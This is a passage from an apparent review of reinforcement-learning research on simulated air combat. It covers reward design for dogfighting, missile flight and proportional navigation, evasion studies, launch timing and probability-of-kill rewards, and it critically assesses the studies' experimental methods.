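| Reward | What the agent observes | Training | Hits by agent 0 | Hits by agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Both aircraft, angles and distance | Short | 0.0 | 0.0 |
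| Zero-sum | Own aircraft only | Short | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Non-zero-sum | Both aircraft, angles and distance | Short | 6.7 ± 7.5 | 2.5 ± 4.0 |
| Non-zero-sum | Own aircraft only | Short | 2.5 ± 3.2 | 4.0 ± 3.7 |
| Non-zero-sum | Both aircraft, angles and distance | Long | 15.0 ± 4.0 | 1.7 ± 1.6 |
| Non-zero-sum | Own aircraft and angles | Long | 8.3 ± 6.6 | 1.3 ± 2.3 |

Only agents trained with the non-zero-sum reward fought, and those trained with the zero-sum reward never landed a hit. Greco concludes that the non-zero-sum reward is what makes useful dogfighting behaviour possible, but the two rewards differ in much more than whether they sum to zero. The zero-sum zone reaches 900 metres and 15 degrees to each side of the nose, while the non-zero-sum zone reaches 1,500 metres and 30 degrees, making it about 18 times larger in volume. The non-zero-sum version also gives 30 points for each hit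 before a kill, whereas the zero-sum version rewards only the kill itself and, once, keeping the opponent in the zone. A fair test would use the same zone and the same rules for hits in both versions, and I suspect the gap would then shrink.

The 5,000-point rewards may also have mattered. Training returns in the zero-sum runs swung by thousands of points, which suggests that crashes decided many of the fights. An agent can then do well by flying safely and waiting for its opponent to make a mistake.

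The fourth row is the most surprising, because those agents observed only their own position, speed and attitude, yet still landed 2.5 and 4.0 hits per fight. Some of those hits probably came from favourable starting positions, or from a habitual turn that swept the zone across the other aircraft. A few hits per fight are therefore poor evidence that an agent can track its opponent. Agent 1 in the short run with full information landed 2.5, no more than either agent in the fourth row.

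The long run with full information did clearly better. Agent 0 averaged 15.0 hits per fight, so it repeatedly kept the opponent in its zone. Each hit removes 5 of 100 health points, so this average was below the 20 hits needed for a kill. Agent 1 had the same aircraft, reward and starting policy but averaged only 1.7 hits. Greco considers this imbalance the main limitation of the result, because training may have produced one dominant agent and one weak one instead of two good ones. Agent 0's score could reflect its opponent's weakness as much as its own skill.

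When Greco removed the opponent's full state and kept the angles, agent 0's average fell to 8.3. This fits the idea that agents fight better when they know more, but Greco trained each condition only once, with one random seed. Greco argues that a fixed seed lets readers attribute differences to the reward and the set-up. Fixing the seed does make a run repeatable, but one run per condition can't show whether another seed would have reversed the order of the results, especially in self-play, where small early differences can grow.

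### What a positional score leaves out

Cao likens NoWeapon to reconnaissance, but the agent has nothing to find out. LAG has no radar model, so the agent always knows where its opponent is. The posture reward doesn't depend on whether the agent identifies the other aircraft or avoids being noticed by it. A crew that wanted to watch without being seen might well choose the long distances that the range factor penalises.

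Pierron and Lahire compare studies' sensors and observability separately from their other features. This is sensible because an agent can score very well on position without being able to search for an opponent. Sun and Tan similarly criticise general-purpose multi-agent benchmarks for leaving out how flight, sensing, energy and weapons constrain each other in long-range combat. NoWeapon models flight realistically, but its reward takes little account of energy, meaning the speed and height an aircraft can trade for turns. Above the safe altitude, an agent that has used up nearly all its speed to get behind an opponent scores the same as one that could stay there for minutes.

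A real reconnaissance task would need a sensor that can lose its target and a reward that depends on what the sensor collects. B-ACE has a small reward of this kind, 0.001 points for keeping an enemy on radar. An agent that earned it at every decision in a full 30-minute episode would collect 1.8 points, compared with 10 for completing the mission.

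## Evading a missile

When the opponent is armed, the agent may have to escape a missile that is much faster than its own aircraft and can turn harder. In the simplest version of this task, the agent is unarmed and only has to survive. Each research group writes its own missile model, and the agent learns to escape that particular missile.

### How a simulated missile flies

Sun and Tan give the equations for the missile in BVR Sim. Along the flight path they come down to

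m × (change in speed per second) = T − D − mg sin θ

D = ½ρV² × C × S

where m is the missile's mass, T the thrust of its motor, D the drag, g gravity and θ the angle of climb. The drag formula has the same form as the one for lift, except that C depends on the Mach number and S is a reference area for the missile. The missile gets lighter while its motor burns. After that T is zero, and the missile coasts and loses speed. Air at 10 km is about a third as dense as at sea level, so a missile flying high keeps its speed for longer, while one that follows a diving aircraft into thicker air slows down sooner. BVR Sim also makes the missile's turning limit depend on its Mach number.

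Cao lists drag, an explosive radius and a lifespan for the missile in LAG. The simulator counts a hit when the missile comes within the explosive radius of its target, instead of modelling the warhead. It removes a missile that has flown longer than its lifespan.

These simulators steer their missiles by *proportional navigation*, a textbook rule based on the line of sight from missile to target. If that line keeps pointing in the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the missile has nothing to correct. If the line rotates, the missile is going to miss, and it turns in proportion to the rotation:

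a = N × V_c × λ̇

Here a is the missile's commanded sideways acceleration, V_c is the closing speed, λ̇ (lambda-dot) is the rate at which the line of sight rotates, in radians per second, and N is a constant, often between 3 and 5.

The formula also shows why the same turn by the aircraft has more effect when the missile is close. Suppose the missile closes at 1,000 m/s with N = 4, and the aircraft's turn creates a relative sideways speed of 100 m/s. At 8 km, the line of sight rotates at 100/8,000 = 0.0125 radians per second, and the missile needs an acceleration of 50 m/s², or about 5 g. At 1 km, the line of sight rotates eight times as fast and the missile needs about 41 g. At 500 metres it needs about 82 g, which is more than most of these simulated missiles can pull, so most would miss.

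The guidance rule can matter as much as the motor. Sun and Tan launched a simulated missile at an F-16 flying straight, 16.21 nautical miles (30 km) away and well off to the side of the launching aircraft's nose. With plain proportional navigation, the missile hit after 36 seconds at Mach 1.35. With a rule that corrects the initial aim and climbs before homing in, it hit after 28 seconds at Mach 1.71, with about 60% more kinetic energy if mass and air temperature are the same. This is a single case whose trajectory records no longer exist, and Sun and Tan call it a sanity check. Still, changing only the guidance rule would make an agent trained against the first missile face a noticeably faster one.

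### Dodge Missile and BVR Gym

Cao doesn't specify the fixed launch rules in LAG's Dodge Missile task, although they determine how difficult it is. A missile launched from far behind a fleeing aircraft may run out of speed even if the agent doesn't maneuver. If missiles are always launched from the same distance, the agent can learn a single well-timed response. Cao reports returns for the unarmed and missile-firing tasks but none for Dodge Missile.

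If Dodge Missile includes the posture reward as well as the penalty for being shot down, the agent is rewarded for pointing at the enemy, usually the source of the missiles. A high return could then come from either good evasion or good positioning between launches, and only a count of missiles evaded would distinguish the two.

In *BVR Gym*, an opponent fires one or two missiles from 40 to 80 km away, and the agent must evade them. The agent knows where each missile was launched but cannot see it in flight. The missile model comes from open sources and uses proportional navigation. The only reward comes at the end of the episode and equals the *miss distance*, the shortest distance between the missile and the aircraft. Training takes about a day of computing, which is modest for this field.

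Each episode starts from a random situation, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one escape. *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024), a related paper by the same four researchers, gives typical ranges. The F-16 starts at 6,000 to 10,000 metres and 300 to 365 metres per second, on any heading, and the missile starts at 9,000 to 11,000 metres. The heading probably matters most, because an aircraft facing the launch has to turn around first, while one already facing away can keep going. An average over random headings therefore mixes easy escapes with hard ones.

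### Why two missiles are harder

The best escape from one missile may lead towards another. Suppose one missile comes from the north and another from the west. Flying south might make the first miss by 6 km and the second by 1 km, while flying east might do the reverse. Flying south-east might make both miss by 4 km. This is the safest choice overall because the aircraft's survival depends on the smaller of the two distances.

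Scukins and colleagues turned this reasoning into a decision aid for the operator of an unmanned aircraft. They defined eight evasive manoeuvres, one for each main compass direction, all of which descend to gain speed and increase the missile's drag. For each manoeuvre, they simulated 50,000 single-missile episodes and trained a neural network to predict the miss distance, using supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) rather than reinforcement learning. When there are several missiles, the program takes the smallest predicted miss distance in each direction and recommends the direction where that distance is largest. It needs no training on combinations of missiles, whose number grows too fast to simulate them all.

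The team illustrated the method with three chosen cases, which do not establish a success rate. Against three missiles from roughly the same side, flying south was safest, but flying east was also fairly safe and might have kept some of the enemy aircraft within the nose radar's view. Against four missiles fired at shorter range from four sides, the networks predicted a hit in every direction, and a missile struck 34 seconds after launch. Against six missiles fired from very far away, the aircraft escaped them all, although the early predictions were too confident.

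The method assumes that the aircraft will stick to one manoeuvre. A reinforcement learning agent, like BVR Gym's, could turn away from the first missile and then deal with the second. But it has to learn that sequence from a single reward at the end of the episode, which doesn't show which turn helped, and it has to judge the progress of two missiles it can't see.

### A missile detected at short range

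Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025), in *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, studied evasion when the warning comes late. Their agent flies a JSBSim F-16 with direct control of the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. The missile appears 5 to 15 km away, in any horizontal direction. It flies at a constant speed between 800 and 1,400 metres per second, can pull 40 to 50 g, and counts as a hit if it comes within 10 metres. Each test ends after 25 seconds. Unlike BVR Gym's agent, theirs receives the missile's position and velocity throughout.

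The strategy consists of three policies, each trained separately with PPO, and a fixed rule that switches between them:

- Beyond 8 km, if the missile is more than 30 degrees away from directly behind, the *large azimuth policy* turns the aircraft away from it.
- Beyond 8 km, if the missile is within 30 degrees of directly behind, the *small azimuth policy* flies away and accelerates.
- Within 8 km, the *short distance policy* turns hard to make the line of sight rotate faster than the missile can follow.

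The researchers chose 8 km after finding that the short distance policy, which they trained first, did worse when the missile started at 12 km than at 8 km, although the aircraft had more time. By the time the missile had closed from 12 km to 8 km, the aircraft was already banked at about 85 degrees, and further tests showed that starting the last stage with level wings gave a much higher success rate. The agent banked early because the reward at every step gives up to 0.5 points for holding an 85-degree bank, up to 0.5 for keeping the nose level and up to 0.6 for rotating the line of sight. Niu and colleagues left this reward unchanged and trained the other two policies to have the aircraft flying fast and nearly level when the missile was 8 km away.

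#### The comparison

They compared the strategy with a policy they had trained to fly a steep turn, a classic pilots' manoeuvre, and with a single learned policy based on earlier work by Yan and colleagues. All three faced the same roughly 72,000 scenarios, 20 for each combination of aircraft speed, missile speed, distance and direction.

| Strategy | Success rate | Average peak acceleration of the missile |
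|---|---|---|
| Three-policy strategy | 80.89% | 44.92 g |
| Single learned policy | 34.14% | 27.46 g |
| Steep turn | 3.34% | 16.27 g |

With this many tests, random variation between scenarios can't explain the gaps. The right-hand column, based on a sample of one test per combination, fits the intended mechanism. The missiles' acceleration limits averaged about 45 g, so the three-policy strategy nearly always pushed them to those limits.

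When the missile first appeared beyond 8 km, the success rate was 85.06%. If the tests covered the distances evenly, the rate would be about 71% for missiles that first appeared between 5 and 8 km, where only the short-distance policy is used.

Both baselines were at a disadvantage, however. The steep turn begins as soon as the missile appears, so in the longer-range tests the aircraft is already banked when it reaches the last 8 km, a condition that Niu and colleagues had found to be poor. A stronger baseline would be a hand-written version of the plan the researchers supplied, in which the aircraft turns away, accelerates, levels its wings, and then turns hard at 8 km. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 80.89% comes from learning and how much from the plan.

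The single learned policy had a different problem. Its largest reward comes at the end of the episode, and the study lists a discount factor of 0.99 with 200 simulation steps per second. If the agent acts at every step, as the step counts suggest, a reward one second away keeps 13% of its value. At that rate, 4,000 points five seconds away are worth 0.17 points, so the policy could barely have learned from the outcome it was supposed to improve. Discounting affects the three-policy strategy much less because its rewards arrive at every step. It also trained for longer, with about 27,000 episodes in total before its learning curves levelled off, compared with 4,500 for the single policy.

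The 25-second limit helps any strategy based on flying away from the missile. If a missile starts 15 km behind an aircraft and flies at 800 metres per second while the aircraft flies directly away at 400, the missile is still 5 km behind after 25 seconds, and the test counts this as a success. The missile's constant speed makes it harder to evade, because it never slows down in a turn. Niu and colleagues chose a constant speed to represent missiles whose motors can fire a second time.

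### Rewarding distance or survival

If the aircraft survives, the single learned policy's final reward is 4,000 points plus 400 for each metre of miss distance beyond the 10-metre hit radius, so ten extra metres add as much as survival.

The table below applies this formula to two invented policies, each facing ten missiles. Policy A escapes all ten, but by only 50 metres each time. Policy B escapes five by 2,000 metres and takes a direct hit from the other five, with a penalty of 20,000 points per hit.

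| Average over ten missiles | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 100% | 50% |
| Miss distance | 50 m | 1,000 m |
| Combined reward | 20,000 | 390,000 |
| Miss distance, counted up to 50 m | 50 m | 25 m |

Rewarding survival produces policy A, while rewarding miss distance, as in BVR Gym, produces policy B, which loses the aircraft half the time. The combined reward also favours B, by a factor of almost 20. If distance counts only up to a cap, A scores higher than B, because a very large miss distance can no longer make up for a hit.

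The same problem can arise here because Scukins and colleagues trained their networks to minimise squared error, which pushes a network towards predicting the average outcome. If similar situations lead to a hit half the time and a 10 km miss otherwise, the network will predict a miss of about 5 km, and the direction will look safe to the operator.

Rewarding distance still has advantages. An untrained agent gets hit nearly every time, and a survival reward gives it the same score whether the missile hits squarely or almost misses. A distance reward can give it credit for improving. Miss distance also measures the safety margin. If the hit radius in the example were 60 metres instead of 10, policy A would lose every aircraft and policy B would still save half. A success rate alone doesn't show this, so a study of evasion should report the distribution of miss distances along with the share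 of missiles evaded.

*An Improved PPO-GTrXL Algorithm for Missile Evasion* (2025) trains an agent by rewarding it more directly for survival-oriented behaviour within the aircraft's flight limits. The agent has only partial information, and its network includes a transformer-based memory of past observations.

The reward formula for the single learned policy has another problem. As printed, it penalises a hit only if the missile is within 10 metres of the aircraft at the last step of the episode. Training episodes did not stop at a hit, so a missile could pass 5 metres from the aircraft and fly on, and the agent would gain 2,000 points instead of losing 5,000. If the code follows the printed formula, training sometimes rewarded the agent for being shot down.

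### When the missile model is a guess

Real missile performance is largely secret, so these simulators rely on public figures and assumptions. Scukins and colleagues assume that the operator has good estimates of the enemy missile's dynamics and guidance, and warn that predicted miss distances will be too large if the real missile is better than estimated.

Niu and colleagues' results depend especially on the missile's turning limit, because their agent survives by flying so that the missile would have to turn harder than it can to hit it. They varied that limit only between 40 and 50 g. The 80.89% is an average over that range and doesn't show how the agent would do against a missile that can turn at 60 g.

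They tested one change that the agent had not trained on, which was to guide the missile by *augmented* proportional navigation. This adds a term for the target's own acceleration, so the missile reacts to a turn sooner and has more turning ability left at the end. The agent's success rate fell from 80.89% to 75.63%. Most of the skill carried over, but the aircraft was hit about a quarter more often, even though the new guidance rule was similar to the one used in training and the speeds and hit radius were the same.

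The six-missile case in Scukins and colleagues' paper shows that the networks can be unreliable when conditions differ more from the training data. The missiles were launched from beyond the 40 to 80 km covered in training, and the networks gave overconfident estimates. The aircraft flew 50 km north before other directions looked better. It survived because the missiles could reach it only if it flew towards them.

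Warning sensors are a further source of error. Scukins and colleagues assume that a sensor detects the flash of the launch, and they test the effect of small errors in the estimated launch point, time and speed. Their direction error is 0.1 degrees, which at 80 km shifts the launch point sideways by only about 140 metres; an error of one degree would shift it by 1.4 km. They can use such errors to give a cautious estimate of the miss distance, such as a 90% chance that the missile will miss by more than 5 km. That percentage accounts for measurement errors but not for errors in the missile model, and it assumes that the sensor detected every launch. If the sensor fails to detect a launch, the program ignores that missile and could recommend flying straight towards it.

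Other simplifications make the simulated missile too effective. Niu and colleagues describe no model of the seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, so their missile always has exact data on how the line of sight is moving and never loses its target. A real seeker has a limited field of view and measurement noise, and the aircraft can release decoys or jam it. Sun and Tan list electronic warfare, terrain, weather and detailed countermeasures among BVR Sim's incomplete features. These omissions make escape harder, while perfect warning and the missile's modest turning limit make it easier. Nobody has measured the net effect, so a simulated success rate of 81% could be too high or too low for a real encounter.

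Pure evasion also leaves out the aircraft's mission. Scukins and colleagues point out that the safest option is often to abandon the mission, and an agent with no mission gives up nothing by running away. An aircraft with its own missile in the air may have to keep its radar pointed at the enemy, so it can't always fly in the safest direction.

Test pilot students have tried evasion agents in a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, which is a modified F-16. Aerospace America describes about half a dozen flights over Edwards in California, in which a crew took off and then handed control to an agent to evade a simulated missile. The crew took over again once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit by it or exceeded the safety limits. These flights could show whether an agent's manoeuvres work in a real aircraft without breaking its limits, but each result still depended on the missile simulation.

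## Deciding when to fire a missile

At each decision, an armed agent must also choose whether to fire. This is harder to learn than choosing a heading because an agent that turns the wrong way can turn back at the next decision, but it cannot take back a launched missile. Sun and Tan describe decisions in long-range combat as "discrete, delayed, and often irreversible". According to *BVR Gym*, a launch takes two to four minutes of simulated time to play out, and a missile fired from outside its range is effectively wasted.

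### How fast random firing empties an aircraft

Training starts with more or less random actions. If an agent fires with probability p at each decision, it waits 1/p decisions on average for each launch, so n missiles last n/p decisions on average. An untrained network with one output for firing and one for holding usually starts near p = 0.5. In BVR Sim's speed tests, each F-16 carries six missiles and the decisions come every 0.4 seconds. An untrained agent would therefore use up its missiles in

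6 / 0.5 = 12 decisions = 4.8 seconds

Starting with a smaller p makes the missiles last longer, but the agent then tries fewer shots. The table shows both effects for six missiles. The last column assumes that the aircraft still has missiles when the ten seconds begin.

| Firing probability per decision | Six missiles last, on average | Chance of a launch in a given 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 seconds | Almost 100% |
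| 0.1 | 24 seconds | 93% |
| 0.01 | 4 minutes | 22% |
| 0.004 | 10 minutes | 10% |

At p = 0.004, the missiles last through a ten-minute fight, but if a good opportunity lasts ten seconds, the agent fires in only about one in ten of them.

In BVR Sim, a request to fire launches a missile only when the aircraft is tracking an eligible target, so the 4.8 seconds start with the first radar track, usually at long range. Much of the agent's early experience would then consist of the longest shots, which are the most likely to miss.

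Penalties for wasted missiles can make this worse. Leaving aside the reward for the mission, B-ACE's default payments for a hit, a miss and a launch make a shot that hits with probability q worth

3q − 0.5(1 − q) − 0.1

which is positive only when q is above about 17%. If 5% of an untrained agent's shots hit, each launch costs it 0.425 points on average. The agent can improve its return by never firing, and once it stops firing it gets no more evidence about better shots.

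*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a milder incentive to save ammunition. Its agents have separate yes-or-no actions for firing a cannon and a rocket, and the reward for a kill depends on how much ammunition remains. An agent that hasn't yet learned to hit anything is therefore not penalized for firing.

### Which decision earned the hit?

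If a shot takes two to four minutes, an agent with BVR Sim's 0.4-second decision interval makes 300 to 600 decisions after firing before the result arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward keeps 4.9% of its value after 300 decisions and 0.24% after 600. A launch penalty is immediate, so it isn't discounted. With B-ACE's rewards and penalties, a 300-decision delay would raise the hit probability needed to break even from 17% to 73%. With a 600-decision delay, the discounted reward for even a certain hit would be smaller than the launch penalty.

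Even with a discount factor closer to 1, the agent still has to work out which decision to credit. A missile can miss because the agent fired too early or because it turned its radar away while the missile still needed guidance, and the result is the same. Safety rewards can make the cause harder to learn. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* includes a penalty when an incoming missile threatens the aircraft, to teach the agent defensive manoeuvres. Such a penalty may lead the agent to abandon a good shot halfway.

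Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Air combat joint strategy learning based on a dual-loop framework*, point out that traditional methods struggle to choose continuous manoeuvres and a discrete launch at the same time. A common shortcut is to treat the launch as a continuous number and round it to yes or no, but the learning algorithm is then adjusting a number whose small changes usually don't affect whether the missile is fired. BVR Sim's current PPO helper avoids the rounding by giving each of its four choices, including fire, its own set of probabilities.

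Zhang and colleagues also use *hindsight experience replay*, which reuses failed episodes by treating the state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. This suits a robot arm that reaches the wrong point, because the attempt still teaches it how to reach that point. When a missile misses, it is less obvious what the substitute goal should be.

### Shoot Missile and its event rewards

In LAG's Shoot Missile task, the agent chooses when to fire as well as how to manoeuvre. Besides the posture and altitude rewards, it receives large *event rewards* of 200 points for shooting down an enemy and −200 for crashing or being shot down by an enemy missile.

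Cao lists no penalty for a launch or a miss. An agent that wastes a missile loses only the chance to use it later, so LAG avoids the pressure never to fire that B-ACE's penalties create. But the agent gets no immediate signal that a shot was wasted.

Cao trained two algorithms on the two-against-two version and recorded their returns at three points in training. Both used hierarchical control.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Return in self-play | Return against the scripted baseline |
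|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 510,000 | 385.27 | 13.52 |
| HAPPO | 1,020,000 | 910.50 | 25.07 |
| HAPPO | 1,500,000 | 782.46 | 1,090.17 |
| HASAC | 130,000 | −6.79 | 4.77 |
| HASAC | 370,000 | 735.59 | 203.80 |
| HASAC | 610,000 | 918.70 | 468.34 |

Cao concludes that HAPPO has a marked advantage in missile combat, and suggests that its policy updates explore complex actions better. The results give this conclusion little support. HAPPO trained for about two and a half times as many steps as HASAC, whose returns were still rising when its record ended. After 510,000 steps, HAPPO was far behind HASAC's results at 610,000, and even its final self-play return was lower than HASAC's. HAPPO leads on only one result, a return of 1,090.17 against the baseline, up from 25.07 at the previous checkpoint.

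Even the best return, 1,090 points, doesn't show how well the agents shot. Two kills are worth 400 points, or 800 if the total counts each kill once for each teammate, so at least 290 points must have come from something else, most likely the posture reward. Counts of launches, hits and kills would measure their shooting directly, but Cao reports only returns.

### The Beta prior

LAG's designers express their prior knowledge about firing with a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability p, such as the chance that a missile hits. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

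p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

Its mean is α/(α + β). The larger α + β is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around that mean.

The Beta distribution is *conjugate* to the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. This means that updating a Beta distribution on such results gives another Beta distribution. The likelihood of k successes in n trials is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), and multiplying it by the density above only changes the exponents:

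Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + k, β + n − k)

Suppose a designer expects about one shot in five to hit, and expresses this as a Beta(2, 8) prior, which has a mean of 0.20. The agent then fires five missiles and three hit. The updated distribution is Beta(5, 10), with a mean of 0.33. This is below the 60% hit rate of the five shots because the prior carries as much weight as ten earlier shots.

Cao does not explain what p stands for in LAG or how the prior enters the policy. If p is the probability of a hit, each launch is a trial and the update makes sense, but the agent still needs a rule for using the estimate to decide whether to fire. If p is the probability of firing, counting launches makes no sense, because how often an agent fires is not evidence that it should.

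A design that would fit the description is to have the network produce two positive numbers, a and b, in place of observed counts. The agent would then fire with probability

p = (α₀ + a) / (α₀ + β₀ + a + b)

where α₀ and β₀ come from the designer and can depend on the situation. As an invented example, take α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 99 in a poor position, and α₀ = 20 and β₀ = 80 in a good one. An untrained network with a = b = 1 would fire with a probability of about 2% per decision in the poor position and 21% in the good one. The agent would keep most of its missiles until it had a reasonable shot, and would still try enough shots to learn from them.

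The prior in this design could also limit what the agent learns. If the code kept a and b at or below 10, the agent could never fire with a probability above 10% in the poor position, even if training showed that firing there was right. A prior that depends on position is already a rough firing rule, so an agent could appear to have learned good timing when the designer had supplied most of it. The simplest check would be to let the prior alone control the trained agent's firing and measure how much worse it does. Cao reports no such test, so we can't tell from his Shoot Missile returns how much of the timing the agent learned.

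### What each simulator leaves to the learner

The agent decides when to fire in LAG's missile tasks, B-ACE and BVR Sim. Sun and Tan explain that in BVR Sim, the simulator chooses the target and the weapon. The agent therefore has no say in whether to use a long-range or short-range missile, though its aircraft can carry both. To let an agent learn target selection, researchers must extend the interface using lower-level commands that the simulator keeps for this purpose. None of these tasks requires a person to approve the launch.

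BVR Sim has optional penalties for launches and for duplicate launches, which presumably means firing a second missile at a target that already has one on its way. A researcher can turn off either penalty by setting its weight to zero. Two studies that use BVR Sim may therefore reward firing differently, and a win rate is hard to interpret unless the study also reports its weights.

At each step, the simulator also returns the action that its scripted opponent would have taken in the agent's place. A researcher can first train the agent to imitate these actions, so that it already fires sensibly when trial and error begins. Further training can erase this behavior entirely, unlike a prior built permanently into the policy.

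*UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* adds launch control based on expert rules to a multi-agent version of PPO. According to the paper, learning to launch is difficult because of the long delay between launch and hit. The rules should prevent the most wasteful launches. But the agent can never find out that a forbidden shot would have worked, so the quality of the rules limits how good its timing can become.

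### BVR Gym's duel

*BVR Gym* lists heading, altitude, throttle and missile launch as the actions for its one-against-one duel. In the duel it reports, however, the missile launches automatically as soon as certain conditions hold, to limit how much the agent has to explore. The results therefore can't show that the agent learned when to fire.

In the duel, the agent fights an opponent that follows a hand-written behaviour tree. Each aircraft has two missiles and always starts from the same position. A fight lasts up to 16 minutes and the agent acts every 10 seconds, so it makes at most 96 decisions. At the end, it receives 1 point for shooting down the opponent and −1 if it is shot down, hits the ground or runs out of time.

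At first the opponent consistently shot the agent down, and the agent's missiles never launched because it didn't get close enough to meet the launch conditions. Later its first missile launched regularly, and later still its second did too. As the agent learned to dodge the opponent's first missile, the opponent used its second more often. By the end of training, the agent won more fights than it lost.

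The agent learned to fly into a position from which the simulator would fire, and it could delay a launch by staying outside the launch conditions. It could not reach a suitable position and hold fire for a better shot, or save its second missile after the first had been launched. These decisions make it hard to manage a limited supply of missiles.

The missile curves show how often each side used its missiles according to the text, but success rates according to the captions, so a rise in the agent's curve could mean more launches or more hits. The win curve is easier to interpret. With rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an average reward of R corresponds to a win rate of (1 + R)/2, so an average of 0.2 would mean 60% wins. But each point averages only ten fights, so chance alone would typically move an evenly matched agent's average reward by about 0.3 in either direction.

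Counting a timeout as a defeat stops the agent from scoring well by running away, as it can in B-ACE. But once both of its missiles have missed, the agent can no longer shoot the opponent down and will nearly always get −1 whether it escapes or not. Apart from discounting, which slightly reduces the penalty for a later defeat, the agent then has no reason to survive, whereas a pilot with no missiles left would want to go home.

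The fixed start is another weakness, because an agent can learn one sequence of turns that works from that start against one opponent.

### Rewarding the chance of a kill

A further difficulty is that missiles in some simulators hit or miss partly at random. An agent can therefore learn to avoid a good shot that missed by bad luck, or to repeat a poor shot that hit by good luck. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, while developing computer-controlled opponents for pilot training at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR.

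Their solution was to reward the missile's *probability of kill*, or Pk, instead of what happened to the target. In their simulator this depended only on how far the missile had flown:

Pk = (80 − distance flown in km) / 80

The reward was up to 0.75 for a missile that reached its target after flying 20 km, and up to 0.25 for one that had flown 60 km. During training the missiles were harmless, so the fight continued after each impact and the agents could learn from several shots.

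The first missile to reach a target earns its full Pk. Each later missile earns its Pk multiplied by whatever remains of an initial 1 point. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method, gives an example with a first missile at 0.1 and a second at 0.8:

first reward = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

second reward = 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72

The total is 0.82, which is also the chance that at least one of the two missiles would have killed (1 − 0.9 × 0.2). Each reward is the probability that that missile would have made the first kill. Enemy missiles also reduce what is left of the same point. If an enemy missile with a Pk of 0.6 arrives first, an agent's missile with a Pk of 0.8 earns only 0.32, so the agents have a reason to take a good shot before the opponent does.

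Probability-of-kill rewards can be much more informative than rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose one firing habit kills 75% of the time and another 65%. With rewards of 1 and 0, an agent would need about 166 fights with each habit before the difference in average reward was twice its standard error. With probability-of-kill rewards, one launch with each habit would show the difference. Toubman and colleagues considered repeating each fight and averaging the results, but decided this would require too much extra simulation.

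#### Did it work?

The agents learned by *dynamic scripting*, without neural networks. In this method, a program assembles a script of hand-written rules for each fight, then raises or lowers each rule's chance of selection according to the result. Some of the rules differed only in the distance at which the aircraft would fire. Two learning aircraft fought one scripted opponent, and each aircraft carried four missiles.

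In the 2015 study, agents trained with the new reward performed 10 to 19.4% better after learning than agents trained with either of two other rewards. One was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The other, a shaped reward, put three quarters of its weight on winning and the rest on the use of time and missiles.

The thesis repeated the comparison with a different missile model, in which a kill was certain up to 50 km and the chance then fell to zero at 80 km. Toubman did 150 training runs for each combination of reward and scenario, far more than most studies in this field. The table gives average win rates at the end of training, in per cent.

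| Reward | Basic | Close range | Evasive | Mixed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 71.5 | 64.5 | 57.1 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| Shaped | 72.8 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 62.5 |
| Probability of kill | 79.2 | 72.3 | 68.3 | 66.0 | 71.5 |

The mean rose by 8 percentage points over the win-or-lose reward, which Toubman reports as a 12.6% increase. With so many runs, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. The new reward did not make learning significantly faster, and its advantage appeared only after 40 to 80 fights.

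But part of the improvement may have another cause. The learning rule in the thesis changes a script's weights by (reward − 0.5) × 100, but never lowers them by more than 25. A win therefore adds 50 and a loss subtracts 25, so the weights of a script that wins 40% of its fights rise by 5 per fight on average. If the same script instead receives a steady probability-of-kill reward of 0.4, its weights fall by 10 per fight. The new reward removes luck, but also raises the kill probability a script needs to keep its weights from falling, from about 33% to 50%. A comparison that held this threshold fixed would show how much of the 8-point improvement came from removing luck.

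The same rule may explain why the shaped reward didn't help. The reward gave losing teams up to 0.25 points, with more for surviving longer and firing more missiles. But the rule applies the same change of −25 for every reward from 0 to 0.25, so these differences had no effect. Wins added between 25 and 50 instead of always 50. Toubman attributes the poor result to the two added terms for missiles and time, and says it shows how hard reward design is, but the same reward might have done better with a different learning rule.

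#### From a formula to a trained estimate

Probability-of-kill rewards need a simulator that supplies the probability. LAG's missile hits if it gets close enough, so LAG supplies none. A researcher would have to estimate it, for example by simulating many launches from similar positions. Kuroswiski and colleagues did something similar for range when they built B-ACE's weapon models. An agent trained on an estimate is likely to find the positions where the estimate is too high, since those give the most reward. Toubman's method also gives no reward for a missile that never reaches its target, even if the shot was sound and the opponent happened to evade it.

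More recent work estimates the probability with machine learning. *PoKER* (2026) presents such a model for air-to-air missiles and stochastic targets, which behave partly at random. Its data are classified, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results. A study that used a model with classified data as a reward would also be hard to reproduce, and outsiders couldn't tell whether its agents had learned to shoot well or had learned the model's mistakes.

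## Choosing opponents: scripted baselines and self-play

A policy adapts to the opponents it trains against, so the choice of opponent affects what it learns as much as the reward does. The main options are scripted opponents and self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, defines self-play broadly enough to include training against past versions of the agent.

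### How a scripted opponent decides

The simplest scripts do not react to the agent. BVR Sim has one that flies straight and one that flies at random. Sun and Tan call its other scripts aggressive, tactical, standoff (presumably keeping its distance) and "mutual-assured-destruction-style" (presumably attacking even if it loses its own aircraft). They suggest using the scripts as practice opponents of rising difficulty and as fixed references for testing. Because a script needs no trained network, another group can easily use the same opponent.

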